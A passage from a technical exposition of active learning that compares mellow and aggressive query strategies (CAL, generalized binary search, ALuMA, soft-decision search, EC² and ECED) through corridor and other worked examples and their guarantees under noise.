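Suppose the dock in the 17-cell corridor is in gap 8, and the cells arrive in the order 5, 12, 3, 14, 7, 10, 8, 9. The learner asks about cell 5, gets the answer "right", and deletes gaps 1 to 4. It asks about cell 12, gets the answer "left", and deletes gaps 12 to 16. Cells 3 and 14 need no question, because all remaining candidates agree on them. The answers for cells 7, 10, 8 and 9 then narrow the candidates to gap 8, for a total of six questions.

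The average is a little lower, at about 5.3 questions. To the left of the dock, CAL asks about a cell only if it is nearer to the dock than every earlier arrival on that side. The k-th arrival is the nearest so far with probability 1/k, so the seven doubtful cells on the left take an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7, or about 2.6 questions. The eight on the right take about 2.7. Halving the candidates takes four questions, and asking about the doubtful cells in random order without skipping any takes 10.7. Most of the saving in the corridor therefore comes from skipping questions whose answers are already known, and choosing questions carefully adds only a little. If the dock is in gap 1 or gap 16, CAL averages 3.3 questions, fewer than halving takes.

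The comparison is similar in a longer corridor. With a million gaps and the dock in the middle, halving would ask 20 questions, CAL about 27, and the random learner about 667,000. Dasgupta calls CAL's performance surprising, since one might expect such a mellow scheme to save only a constant fraction of the labels.

CAL doesn't need an explicit list of candidates either. When a state arrives, the learner can add it to the labeled states, first as "left" and then as "right", and run an ordinary learning algorithm on each version. If the algorithm finds a consistent candidate both times, the label is still undetermined and the learner asks. If it finds one only once, the label used in that run is correct.

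How many labels CAL needs in general depends on how fast the doubtful region shrinks. Hanneke introduced a measure of this in 2007, the disagreement coefficient θ. Consider all the candidates that differ from the correct one on at most a fraction r of the states, and let D(r) be the fraction of states on which at least two of them disagree. Then θ is the largest value of D(r)/r for any r. In a long corridor, candidates within r of the correct one have their docks at most that far to either side, so D(r) is 2r and θ is 2. To bring the error below ε, CAL needs at most about

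θ · d · log(1/ε)

labels, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of states that the candidates can label in every possible combination. A learner that labels random states needs at least order d/ε.

CAL saves little at first when θ is large. Suppose a cleaning robot should clean one unbroken stretch of a corridor, of unknown position and length, and drive on everywhere else. If the stretch covers 1% of the corridor, θ is at least 100, because a candidate that places a tiny stretch anywhere in the corridor is wrong about only slightly more than 1% of it. CAL has to ask about every new cell until one is in the stretch, which takes about 100 questions on average. After that it only has to find the two ends, and Dasgupta notes that it then behaves as if θ were 4.

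Robots often meet states one at a time as they work. In confidence-based autonomy (Chernova and Veloso, 2009), the robot acts on its own when its classifier is confident and asks its teacher for a demonstration when confidence falls below a threshold. It is a mellow learner because it asks about doubtful states as it meets them instead of searching for the most informative one. But it measures doubt by one classifier's confidence rather than by disagreement among candidates, so it can be confident and wrong even when the teacher never errs. The teacher can therefore also step in and correct it.

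### Halving the version space

Without noise, generalized binary search (GBS) is the standard aggressive algorithm. The learner repeatedly asks about the state in the pool that splits the weight of the version space most evenly, and it stops when the remaining candidates agree on every state in the pool. With the dock in gap 8, the learner asks about cells 9, 5, 7 and 8.

GBS is greedy, meaning it looks only one question ahead, so an even split now may leave candidates that are hard to separate later. At the three junctions of the previous section it needed two questions, while the best strategy needs 1.6 on average. Dasgupta proved in 2005 that, with two possible labels, GBS asks on average at most order log(1/p_min) times as many questions as the best possible strategy. Here p_min is the smallest weight of any candidate, and the average is over correct candidates drawn from the prior. Golovin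 and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, also credit Kosaraju and colleagues (1999) with this factor. They report that Guillory and Bilmes (2009) obtained the same guarantee for more than two labels, the usual case in IRL.

The logarithm comes from diminishing returns. Suppose some strategy can identify the correct candidate in k questions. Whatever the learner has already asked, those k questions would remove all the remaining wrong candidates, so roughly speaking at least one of them must remove at least 1/k of their weight. The greedy question removes at least as much. After t greedy questions, at most a fraction (1 − 1/k)ᵗ of the wrong weight is left, which is less than e^(−t/k). The learner needs about k · ln(1/p_min) questions to bring this fraction below the weight of the lightest candidate. The argument requires that a question's expected benefit never grows as other answers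 come in, a property Golovin and Krause call adaptive submodularity. They proved that the reduction in the weight of the version space has this property when all candidates are equally likely, and extended their guarantee to other priors.

Their general theorem originally gave a single logarithm for a much wider class of problems, but the proof contained an error, and the corrected version of 2017 gives the square, (ln(1/p_min) + 1)². Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, restored the single logarithm for a slightly narrower class that still covers most applications. For N equally likely candidates, their factor is about 4(1 + ln N). They also point out that no efficient algorithm can do better than a logarithm across the whole class, unless P = NP. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) gives a lower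 bound on the constant.

For 500 equally likely candidates, as many as Melo and Lopes used, the newer factor is about 29 and the squared one about 52. For the 16 candidates in the corridor, both are around 15, even though GBS is optimal there. The theorems limit how much worse than optimal GBS can be, but they are little help in predicting how many questions a particular task will take.

### Why the guarantee is relative to the best strategy

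A guarantee in absolute numbers would be more useful, but with some pools every learner has to ask about every state. Suppose a robot patrols 100 rooms, at most one of which has a leak, and the expert says "stop" in the leaking room and "move on" elsewhere. If there is no leak, each answer rules out a leak only in the room asked about, so every learner, aggressive or mellow, has to ask about all 100.

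Simple geometric problems can have the same structure. Gonen and colleagues repeat Dasgupta's example, in which the states are evenly spaced on a circle and the candidates are flat cuts through space. A cut can separate any single state from all the others, so even if every other state is labeled negative, the learner still doesn't know the last label. With 1/ε states, it needs 1/ε questions to reach an error below ε, while a learner that receives labels for randomly chosen states needs only about log(1/ε) times as many.

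Requiring a clear gap between the two labels doesn't solve the problem. In d dimensions, one can place on the order of 1/ρᵈ states on a sphere so that a cut can separate each from the rest with a gap of ρ on both sides.

Comparing GBS with the best strategy for the same pool accounts for this difficulty. If the pool requires 100 questions, even the best strategy asks 100, and GBS cannot do worse because it never asks about the same state twice. However, finding the best strategy is usually intractable, so the user doesn't know how many questions it asks. The guarantee multiplies that number by a factor, so the user cannot plan the expert's time from the guarantee alone.

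### ALuMA

GBS is hard to run when there are infinitely many candidates. Linear classifiers are the best-studied case. Each state is a vector x of d numbers, each candidate is a vector w of length at most 1, and the label is the sign of their inner product ⟨w, x⟩. The candidates fill a ball in d dimensions, and each answer removes part of it. The weight of the candidates that predict a given label is now a volume, and computing it exactly is intractable when d is large.

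Tong and Koller proposed volume halving for these classifiers in 2002 but had to approximate it. One approximation was to ask about the state nearest to the plane that separates the known labels with the widest gap. None of their approximations provably follows the halving rule.

Gonen and colleagues estimated the volumes by random sampling instead. Their algorithm is called ALuMA, for Active Learning under a Margin Assumption, and it takes a budget of T questions:

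1. For every state it has not asked about, estimate the volume of candidates behind each label, to within about a third.
2. Ask about the state with the largest product of the two estimates. (The more even the split, the larger the product.)
3. Cut away the candidates that the answer contradicts.
4. After T questions, draw random candidates from what is left, and label every state in the pool by majority vote.

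ALuMA estimates the volumes, so it may miss the most even split. Unless the sampling fails, though, the product of the two volumes for the state it picks is at least a quarter of the largest possible. The user sets the allowed probability of failure. At 5%, the final vote uses 266 random candidates.

The vote lets the learner stop before it has eliminated every wrong candidate. This matters because p_min can be tiny. If two states are almost identical, only a sliver of the ball gives them different labels, and a guarantee based on p_min has to allow for the possibility that the correct candidate is in that sliver. Gonen and colleagues replaced p_min with P(h), the share of the ball that produces the correct labels. They proved that ALuMA labels the whole pool correctly, with the chosen probability, if the budget is at least

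T = 4 · (2 ln(1/P(h)) + ln 2) · OPT

where OPT is the number of questions the best strategy needs in the worst case. After this many questions, at least two thirds of the remaining volume gives the correct labels, so the vote comes out right. The proof uses Golovin and Krause's result on how much weight a greedy learner removes in a fixed number of questions. The error in their other theorem doesn't affect it.

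The share P(h) is large when there is a clear gap between states with different labels. The margin ρ is the distance from the best separating plane to the nearest state, with every state scaled to length 1. Moving w by less than ρ changes no labels, so a ball of radius ρ/2 fits inside the region of correct candidates, and P(h) is at least (ρ/2)ᵈ. ALuMA therefore needs at most order d · log(1/ρ) times as many questions as the best strategy. With 10 dimensions and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives a factor of about 242, which is again far too loose for planning.

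Some of this looseness is unavoidable. Gonen and colleagues constructed pools on which even exact halving needs order log(1/ρ) questions, while the best strategy needs only order log log(1/ρ). They left open whether the factor d is necessary. They also showed that approximate halving can perform badly without the vote. In their example, half of the prior weight is on the correct labelling, but the learner keeps choosing slightly uneven splits that each remove very little, and it ends up asking about the entire pool.

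The main theorem holds for any set of candidates and any prior, as long as there are two labels, so it also covers a finite set of rewards in a task with two actions. For their experiments, Gonen and colleagues used a cheaper version that draws 1,000 random candidates before each question and counts their votes. GBS-IRL is similar, but keeps one fixed set of candidates. (They also adapted ALuMA to slightly non-separable data.)

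### Two circles: where the mellow learner pays

In the corridor, CAL asked only slightly more questions than halving. Gonen and colleagues adapted another of Dasgupta's examples to show that the difference can be exponential. Two horizontal circles lie one above the other in three-dimensional space, with 1/ε states evenly spaced on each. The lower circle is centred at the origin, and the candidates are planes through the origin. Each plane cuts the lower circle in half, but may cut the upper circle anywhere or miss it.

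Nearly all the states the learner draws come from the upper circle. With 100 states on each circle, only about one draw in 2,400 comes from the lower one. Each upper state accounts for a fraction of almost ε of the draws, so the learner must get every upper state right to bring its error below ε/2.

On its own, the upper circle is like the leaking rooms. If all its labels are the same, the learner has to check every state to rule out that the plane cuts off just one. The lower circle makes this unnecessary, because its labels always change at two opposite places, which the learner can find by repeated halving in order log(1/ε) questions. From these places the learner can work out which way the plane tilts, and then ask about the two upper states furthest apart in that direction. If these two have the same label, so does the entire upper circle. If they differ, the learner finds the borders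 between them by further halving.

An aggressive learner can use the shortcut only if its pool contains lower states. Gonen and colleagues proved that with a pool of order 1/ε states, every active learner needs order 1/ε questions, because the pool probably contains no lower states. With a pool of order log²(1/ε)/ε², which is enough to include every state on both circles, ALuMA needs only order log²(1/ε) questions. One logarithm comes from the number of questions the best strategy needs, and the other from the greedy factor, since the margin here is of order ε.

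CAL needs on the order of 1/ε questions, however large the pool is, because it takes states in the order they come. With probability at least one half, it goes through the whole upper circle before it reaches the first lower state, and by then it has asked all the questions that the lower circle would have made unnecessary.

The aggressive learner needs many unlabelled states to gain its advantage. With 100 states per circle and a 5% chance of failure, the proof uses a pool of about two million draws. An agent with a model of its environment can list these states with no extra effort, but a robot that must visit them cannot. At this size, the guarantee for ALuMA is also no use as an estimate of how many questions are needed, since it exceeds 700 for a problem with 200 states. The theorem does show how the two counts grow as ε shrinks, and for small enough ε the difference between them becomes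 very large.

### Small margins: where volume splitting pays

Halving the volume can also be the worse choice. Suppose the dock is equally likely to be anywhere along a one-kilometre corridor, and the robot stops at only 15 places: one half of the way along, one quarter, one eighth, and so on. The dock is in the first three centimetres, to the left of all 15.

A learner that halves the volume asks about the place at one half, then the one at one quarter, then the one at one eighth, and so on. Each answer is "left", which rules out half of the remaining dock positions but settles the answer for only one place, so the learner asks about all 15. Ordinary binary search over the list of places would take four questions, and CAL would take 3.3 on average.

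The volume-splitting learner did badly because its prior made this dock position very improbable. If the dock had been placed at random according to that prior, the learner would have needed only two questions on average, since half the time the first answer is "right" and no more questions are needed. CAL would have needed about 3.9 on average. CAL depends less on the prior because it only considers which candidates are still possible, not how much weight they have.

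Gonen and colleagues prove the general version for thresholds on a line. Exact volume splitting needs at most on the order of log(1/ρ) questions, where ρ is the distance from the threshold to the nearest state. Binary search over a pool of m states needs about log₂ m questions, and CAL needs a similar number if the target error is about 1/m. CAL is therefore better when the margin ρ is small compared with the target error, and volume splitting when it is large.

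Binary search over the places is just as aggressive as splitting the volume, so this example is evidence against shrinking volume, not against aggressive learning in general. A learner could instead always ask the question that settles the most labels. Gonen and colleagues considered this for linear classifiers but didn't know whether such a learner could be guaranteed to stay close to the best strategy.

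CAL also has a guarantee for states spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions. The disagreement coefficient is then of order √d, so CAL needs exponentially fewer labels than a random learner as ε shrinks. Gonen and colleagues had no comparable result for ALuMA, although ALuMA did better than CAL in their tests on such data.

### The experiments of Gonen and colleagues

Gonen and colleagues compared ALuMA and CAL with three other learners. The first used Tong and Koller's shortcut, and the second requested labels for randomly chosen examples. The third, query by committee (QBC), draws random candidates from the version space and requests a label when they disagree. QBC is less mellow than CAL because it usually skips a state if only a few candidates disagree with the rest. All five learners used majority voting for their final labels because it had improved every one of them.

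The first tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 6,000 training images of each digit. The learners had to tell 3 from 5, and 4 from 7. ALuMA and the Tong–Koller shortcut made no errors on the training images after at most 1,000 labels. Over the same 1,000 labels, CAL did no better than labelling randomly chosen images. The images have 784 dimensions, one per pixel, so the version space probably still contained candidates that disagreed about almost every new image, and CAL could skip almost none of them.

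The aggressive learners also did better on a set of 1,000 newsgroup posts, reduced to 300 dimensions, and on artificial data spread uniformly over a sphere. On the sphere, their lead was larger in 100 dimensions than in 10.

The last test was on a pool designed to be hard for mellow learners. An octahedron in d dimensions has 2ᵈ faces but only 2d corners. Each candidate labels one face positive, along with the corners that belong to it. A question about a face usually rules out a single candidate, while a question about a corner rules out half of them. In a simpler version of this pool, d questions about corners are enough, but with probability at least 1/e CAL asks at least (2ᵈ + d)/(2d + 3), which is 993 for d = 15. The experiment gave these numbers of labels to reach zero error:

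| Dimensions | ALuMA | Tong–Koller shortcut | QBC | CAL | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 156 | 50 | 308 | 1,008 |
| 12 | 38 | 735 | 113 | 862 | 3,958 |
| 15 | 55 | 959 | 150 | 2,401 | more than 20,000 |

The Tong–Koller shortcut did about as well as ALuMA on every other dataset, but here it did much worse than ALuMA and even worse than QBC. An aggressive rule that only approximates halving can therefore fail on an unfamiliar problem even if it has worked well on others. ALuMA's guarantee gives some protection against this, although its constants are too large for it to predict the counts in the table.

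The MNIST result is the strongest evidence for aggressive learning, because nobody designed those images to make CAL perform badly. But all these problems were separable and had two labels, and the classifiers were linear, so the experiments don't show how large the advantage would be for a robot with five actions and a human teacher.

### What each approach risks

A mellow learner mainly risks wasting the expert's time. It will ask about a state even if only one candidate in a million disagrees with the rest, so in high dimensions it can end up asking about nearly every state.

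An aggressive learner asks fewer questions but depends more on its model of the candidates. In the kilometre-long corridor, a misleading prior made it ask about every place, though it still found the right labels. It can also go wrong because the states it asks about are not representative. The survey *Active Learning* (Hino, 2020) notes that random examples carry information about which states are common, and that active selection loses this information. Methods that pick representative states can restore some of it, but they need many more labels.

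Dasgupta gives an example in which no number of labels corrects the problem. The states lie on a line in four groups, and the learner looks for a threshold with negative labels to the left and positive ones to the right:

| Group, from left to right | Share of states | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | negative |
| 2 | 5% | positive |
| 3 | 5% | negative in the left half, positive in the right half |
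| 4 | 45% | positive |

In a common aggressive heuristic, the learner asks about a few random states, fits a threshold to the labels, and then keeps asking about the state nearest to the threshold. The random states will probably all come from the two large groups, so the first threshold falls in group 3. The learner then asks only about states in group 3 and never finds out that group 2 is positive. It settles on a threshold with an error of 5%, although one between groups 1 and 2 would have an error of 2.5%.

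This example is non-separable because no threshold fits all the labels. In a separable problem, the learner can avoid the bias by asking questions until the answers determine every label in the pool. As Golovin and Krause point out, it then has all the labels for a random sample of states, so the usual guarantees for random samples apply.

CAL in its original form is no safer when every candidate is wrong. Suppose cell 6 arrives first in the corridor with docks in gaps 4 and 12. The expert says "left", and CAL deletes gaps 6 to 16. When cell 10 arrives, CAL records "left" without querying the expert, who would have said "right". CAL queries the expert only when its remaining candidates disagree, so no answer can contradict all of them. It settles on one of the two docks, depending on the order of arrival, and doesn't detect the other.

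Mellow learning is easier to adapt to noisy answers than aggressive learning. The learner can keep a candidate until it is clearly worse than the best one, instead of deleting it at its first mistake, and go on asking wherever the remaining candidates disagree. The A² algorithm of Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) was an early method of this kind. In 2011, Dasgupta wrote that the only schemes known to work on non-separable data were mellow, and that finding more aggressive ones was the biggest open problem in this line of research.

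## Binary search when some answers are wrong

Plain halving cannot recover from a wrong answer. Suppose the dock is in gap 12 of the 17-cell corridor, and the expert points the wrong way 10% of the time (q = 0.9 and b = 0.1). The learner asks four questions and finds the dock only if all four answers are correct, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the expert wrongly says "left" in cell 9, the learner deletes gaps 9 to 16, including gap 12. It then asks about cells 5, 7 and 8, the expert correctly says "right" each time, and the learner settles on gap 8. Like CAL in the corridor with two docks, it never encounters a contradiction.

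### Repeating each question

The learner can ask each question several times and go with the majority. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, the majority of five is wrong with probability 0.0086. Four steps then take 20 questions, with a 3.4% risk of failure. A learner that moves on as soon as three answers agree runs the same risk but asks only about 13 questions on average.

Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analysed this method for any finite set of candidates with two labels. If halving takes n₀ questions without noise, the learner can keep the risk of failure below δ by asking each question ln(n₀/δ)/(½ − b)² times. In the corridor, with δ = 0.05, the formula gives 28 repeats per question, although five are enough. It does show that a longer search needs more repeats at every step, because one wrong majority is enough to lose the correct candidate.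 With a million gaps, a 20-step search with seven repeats per step (140 questions) still fails 5.3% of the time.

Repeating questions preserves most of the advantage of active learning. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (Zhou, Price and Nguyen, 2025) gives an example with N positions and an expert who becomes less reliable close to the threshold. Binary search with repeated questions needs order log N · log log N labels, while learning from labels at random positions needs order N.

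Repeating a question helps only if the noise is fresh, meaning that each answer's error is independent of the others. If the noise is persistent, the expert gives the same wrong answer however often the learner asks. Pressing the wrong key is fresh noise, but many human mistakes probably persist. For example, an expert may misread the map and keep relying on that reading, or may remember the first answer and repeat it to be consistent.

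Persistent noise limits what any learner can find out. Suppose the expert has one fixed answer for each cell, wrong with probability 0.1 independently of the others, and the learner asks about all 17 cells. Gaps 11 and 12 differ only in the label of cell 12. If the answer there is wrong, gap 11 fits the answers better than gap 12, and the learner can't correct this by asking more questions. When the dock is in gap 12, picking the gap that fits best succeeds only about 71% of the time, slightly better than the 66% that halving achieves with four questions. Most failures pick a nearby gap, and mistaking gap 12 for gap 11 makes the robot move the wrong way in only one cell.

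Errors with a common cause can be worse than independent errors. If the expert misremembers the dock as being in gap 8, all 17 answers fit gap 8, so the learner cannot detect the mistake from the answers.

### Lowering weights instead of deleting candidates

A learner can also keep every candidate and lower the weight of those an answer contradicts, using the Bayesian update described earlier with its factors q̂ and b̂. It asks about the cell where the weights are most evenly split. Nowak calls this soft-decision GBS.

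Suppose q̂ = 0.9 and b̂ = 0.1, and the expert again makes a mistake on the first question. All 16 gaps start with a weight of 0.0625. The answer "left" in cell 9 multiplies gaps 1 to 8 by 0.9 and gaps 9 to 16 by 0.1. After rescaling to a total of 1, each gap in the first half has a weight of 0.1125 and each gap in the second half 0.0125. The most even split is now at cell 5, where the expert correctly answers "right". That lowers gaps 1 to 4 and raises all the others, including gap 12:

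| Cell asked about | Answer | Gaps 1–8 | Gaps 9–16 | Gap 12 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| 9 | left (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| 5 | right | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.021 |
| 7 | right | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.035 |
| 8 | right | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.055 |
| 9 | right | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.109 |

The first four questions are the same as in plain halving, which would now stop at gap 8. But three answers of "right" in a row have made the right half of the corridor plausible again, so the soft learner asks about cell 9 again. This time the expert answers correctly, and the learner continues its search in the right half, having repeated only the question whose earlier answer had become doubtful.

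This recovery also depends on fresh noise. If the expert's mistake about cell 9 is persistent, the second answer is "left" again, and the weight of gaps 1 to 8 rises from 0.56 to 0.92 because the learner counts one mistake as two independent pieces of evidence. With persistent noise, the learner should use the answer for each cell only once and ask about cell 10 or 11 instead.

### The minimum number of questions

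Information theory sets a lower limit on the number of questions. Without noise, the answer to an evenly split question carries one bit. With 10% errors, the expert's own randomness accounts for 0.47 bits of that, which leaves

1 + 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits.

At this error rate, the answer to a question with two possible answers carries at most 0.53 bits. Identifying one of 16 equally likely candidates takes four bits, so the learner needs at least 4/0.53, or about 7.5, questions on average. If the learner may pick the wrong candidate 5% of the time, the minimum falls only to about 6.6. The expert's reliability matters much more. At an error rate of 30%, an answer carries at most 0.12 bits, which raises the minimum from about 7.5 questions to about 34.

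An answer can carry more information when the expert has more options. If there are five actions and the expert errs 10% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the four wrong actions, each answer carries at most 1.65 bits.

As Nowak notes, noisy binary search is equivalent to coding a message for a noisy line when the sender can see what the receiver got. The position of the dock is the message, and each answer is a symbol that may arrive garbled. Repeating every question corresponds to sending every symbol several times, which is an inefficient code. Horstein proposed a method like soft-decision search for this problem in 1963, and Burnashev and Zigangirov proved in 1974 that a discrete version is near-optimal. Their proof relies on the candidates and the questions having a common order, as gaps and cells do in the corridor, but most sets of reward functions have no such order.

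### Nowak's two conditions

Nowak replaced this order with two weaker conditions, in a paper that reached its journal version in 2011. One concerns the coherence parameter c*, which measures how evenly the available questions can split the candidates. Write h(x) = +1 if candidate h says "right" in cell x and −1 if it says "left". Then

c* = min over P of max over h of |Σ P(x) · h(x)|

where P is any set of probabilities for picking a cell at random. If c* is 0, there is a way to pick cells at random so that every candidate predicts "left" and "right" equally often.

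In the corridor, P can put probability ½ on each of cells 1 and 17. Every candidate assigns "right" to cell 1 and "left" to cell 17, so every sum is zero and c* = 0. Asking about either cell gives the learner no information because the candidates all agree there, but this agreement guarantees that their weighted vote is "right" at one end of the corridor and "left" at the other, so it must change somewhere in between.

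The other condition makes the change gradual. Two questions are neighbours if their answers differ under at most one candidate, and a problem is 1-neighborly if a chain of neighbours connects every pair of questions. The corridor meets this condition because cells k and k + 1 have different labels only if the dock is in gap k. As the learner moves from cell 1 to cell 17, the vote shifts by one candidate at a time, so it comes close to an even split at some point unless a single candidate carries most of the weight.

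Without noise, the two conditions guarantee that GBS needs at most seven questions in the corridor, where it actually needs four. For the noisy case, Nowak had to modify the soft learner slightly. When one candidate is far ahead, no question splits the weight evenly. Suppose gap 8 has a weight of 0.9 although the dock is in gap 12. The leading answer is "right" in cell 8 and "left" in cell 9. The correct candidate says "right" in both, so only a question about cell 9 is likely to expose the mistake. The learner cannot know this, so it picks one of the two cells at random. (As printed, the rule uses strict inequalities that would prevent this random choice in the corridor, but the proof needs it.)

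The proof follows the odds against the correct candidate, (1 − p)/p, where p is its current weight. If b̂ is at least b, these odds never rise on average, whatever the learner asks. If b̂ is strictly greater than b and the problem is 1-neighborly, every question of the modified learner shrinks them on average by a factor of at least 1 − λ. The learner can name the wrong candidate only if the odds have not fallen below 1, which gives the theorem:

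P(wrong candidate after n questions) ≤ N · (1 − λ)ⁿ

λ = min{(1 − c*)/2, 1/4} · (1 − b̂q/q̂ − bq̂/b̂)

Here N is the number of candidates. The second factor in λ is zero when b̂ = b, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a learner that assumes exactly the right error rate. This is a weakness of the proof, not of the exact update. The odds fall in a typical run, but rare unlucky runs dominate the average and keep it from falling.

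With an error rate of 0.1, the best choice for the bound is b̂ = 0.25. Each answer then shifts the weights by a ratio of three to one instead of nine to one, and λ is 0.1. For a 5% risk of failure, the theorem requires 55 questions with 16 gaps and 160 with a million. Both numbers are higher than repetition needs, and far above the information limits of about 7.5 and 38. The theorem's advantage is that its bound grows only with log N, while Nowak's bound for repetition has an extra logarithmic factor. He conjectured that repetition cannot avoid this factor, and left open whether any method can when the learner has no upper limit on the error rate.

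The coherence parameter can also make an easy problem look hard. If the robot could not ask about cells 1 and 17, the candidate for gap 1 would assign "left" to every remaining cell. That would raise c* from 0 to 1 and make the bound useless, even though halving never uses those two cells. A high c* can also reflect real difficulty. If exactly one of 100 rooms has a leak and the robot can only ask about single rooms, c* is 0.98, and every learner has to check the rooms one by one. If the robot could ask whether the leak is in a given group of rooms, seven questions would be enough without noise.

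*Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) shows that the neighborly condition can also be too crude. If neighbouring questions differ on up to k candidates, Nowak's noise-free bound grows in proportion to k, and in several of the paper's examples k is at least of order √N. The paper proposes a different condition for such cases.

Melo and Lopes extended the noisy theorem to more than two actions and used it for GBS-IRL. Zhou and colleagues applied soft weighting to an infinite set of candidates, each of which gives a probability for the label instead of a fixed label. They found that a single answer may not raise the correct candidate's weight. Suppose the correct candidate has a weight of 0.01 and predicts that the expert is equally likely to choose left or right. The rest of the weight is split evenly between a candidate that predicts "left" for certain and one that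 predicts "right" for certain. After either answer, the correct candidate still has a weight of 0.01. But if the learner asks the same question twice, the two answers differ half the time, which rules out both wrong candidates.

Zhou and colleagues therefore ask every chosen question twice, which again requires fresh noise. They proved that the number of labels their algorithm needs is at most polynomial in the number the best possible algorithm needs, up to a factor of d² in d dimensions and logarithmic factors. To their knowledge, this is the first guarantee of its kind for active logistic regression.

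### Asking only what matters for the decision

The methods so far all try to identify the correct candidate. The method in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) tries to identify only the right decision, and is designed for persistent noise.

The first step is to turn the noisy problem into a noise-free one. Suppose the dock can only be in gap 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15, and the expert always answers wrongly about exactly one of the 17 cells. The learner makes 17 copies of each candidate, one for each cell where the error could be. Each of these 85 copies predicts every answer with certainty, so the learner can delete a copy when an answer contradicts it. The correct answers for any two docks differ in at least three cells, so one error cannot make the docks look alike. The learner only needs to find which group of 17 contains the correct copy,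 not which copy it is.

GBS can do very badly here because it ignores the groups. Suppose exactly one of 100 equally likely rooms has a leak, and the robot has to turn off the electricity only if the leak is in room 100. One question about room 100 is enough. But every question separates one room from the other 99, so GBS rates all the questions equally. It may go through the rooms in order and need about 50 questions on average.

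Scoring questions by their information about the right group solves this example but fails in others. Suppose there are 1,024 possible docks and a 50% chance that the expert has confused left and right throughout. One test question would reveal whether the expert has confused them, and ten halving questions would then find the dock. But none of these 11 questions gives any information about the dock by itself. The test question isn't about the dock, and the answer to a halving question is equally likely to be "left" or "right" wherever the dock is. If the learner can also ask "Is it dock k?" and always gets a correct answer, it will choose these questions because each gives a little information immediately. It then needs about 512 questions on average instead of 11. Golovin and colleagues proved that the same problem affects any rule that scores questions one step ahead using only the probabilities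 of the groups, including the value of information, the idea behind EMG.

Their own algorithm is called EC², for equivalence class edge cutting:

1. Group the copies by the decision they call for.
2. Draw an edge between every two copies in different groups, and weight it by the product of their probabilities.
3. Ask the question that is expected to cut the most weight. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out the copy at either end.
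4. Stop when all the remaining copies are in one group.

In the rooms example, a question about room 100 cuts every edge, while a question about any other room cuts an average of 2% of the weight, so EC² starts with room 100. In the confused-expert example, the test question cuts three quarters of the weight, because it rules out one of the two copies for every dock, and an edge survives only if the copies at both ends do. The learner can compute these weights with one pass over the copies for each question, without drawing the edges.

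The amount of weight cut is adaptive submodular, the property behind the guarantee for GBS without noise. From it, Golovin and colleagues derived the guarantee that EC² asks on average at most

2 · ln(1/p_min) + 1

times as many questions as the best strategy, where p_min is the probability of the least likely copy. They presented it as the first guarantee of this kind for Bayesian active learning with noisy answers. It covers correlated errors and questions that differ in cost, but the learner must know the prior and the noise model. The learner is also only guaranteed to reach the decision it would have made after asking every question, and with persistent noise that decision may be wrong.

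How useful the factor is depends on the number of error patterns. It is about 10 for the 85 copies above. If each of the 15 doubtful cells in the original corridor has an independent 10% chance of a wrong answer, the least likely copy has probability 0.1¹⁵/16 and the factor is about 76, although there are only 15 useful questions to ask.

The constants are also in doubt, because Golovin and colleagues took them from the general theorem on greedy learners, whose first proof contained an error. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* shows that the corrected version, with the squared logarithm, is wrong too. In its counterexample, the greedy learner's cost is at least 1.3 times that of the best strategy, while the formula gives a maximum ratio of 1. A later theorem by Al-Thani and colleagues would still give a factor of order ln(1/p_min) wherever its conditions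 hold.

The rule for choosing which pair of lotteries to offer next made a clear difference in an experiment by Golovin and colleagues on how people decide between lotteries. They simulated people who followed one of four economic theories and sometimes chose the less attractive lottery. GBS, the value of information and a rule that picks the least predictable answer all did significantly worse than random questions. Information gain did better than random, and a fast approximation of EC² did best. When the parameters of the theories were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than the approximation. The simulated people erred most often when two lotteries were almost equally attractive, so an unpredictable answer often meant only that the person was nearly indifferent. The experiment did not test soft-decision GBS.

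### When no candidate can be ruled out

Edge cutting requires answers that rule something out. If there are too many error patterns to list, the learner has to work with probabilities, and no edge disappears completely. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) shows that the learner can't fix this by multiplying each edge's weight by the likelihood of the answer under both of its candidates and asking the question expected to reduce the total weight the most.

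In their example, three candidates have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and only the third calls for a different decision. The edges have a total weight of 0.24. One question has two possible answers, each with a probability of ½ under every candidate. Either answer multiplies each edge's weight by ¼, so the total falls by 0.18. The other question has no noise and reveals whether the first candidate is correct, but it reduces the total by only 0.112 on average, so the learner would choose the random question even though its answer gives no information about the candidates.

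Chen and colleagues correct this with an algorithm called equivalence class edge discounting (ECED). For each candidate, it divides the likelihood of the answer by the likelihood of the most probable answer under that candidate. A candidate therefore loses weight only if a different answer was more probable under it. ECED also subtracts an offset so that a question with a purely random answer always scores zero. In the example, the two questions now score 0 and 0.112, so the learner picks the useful one.

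ECED's guarantee holds for persistent noise if each question has two possible answers, the errors are independent, and a question's error rate is the same under every candidate. For a fixed noise level, ECED needs at most order k · (log(kn/δ) · log(n/δ))² questions to bring the expected error below δ, where n is the number of candidates and k is the number of questions the best strategy needs to reach a stricter error target. The squared logarithms make this guarantee much weaker than the one for EC².

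*Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (2023) improves the factor for a related class of noisy ranking problems. With m scenarios, its algorithm stays within a factor of order log m of the best strategy. *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) adapts edge cutting to neural networks that request labels in batches.

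## The GBS-IRL algorithm and its bound on the number of questions

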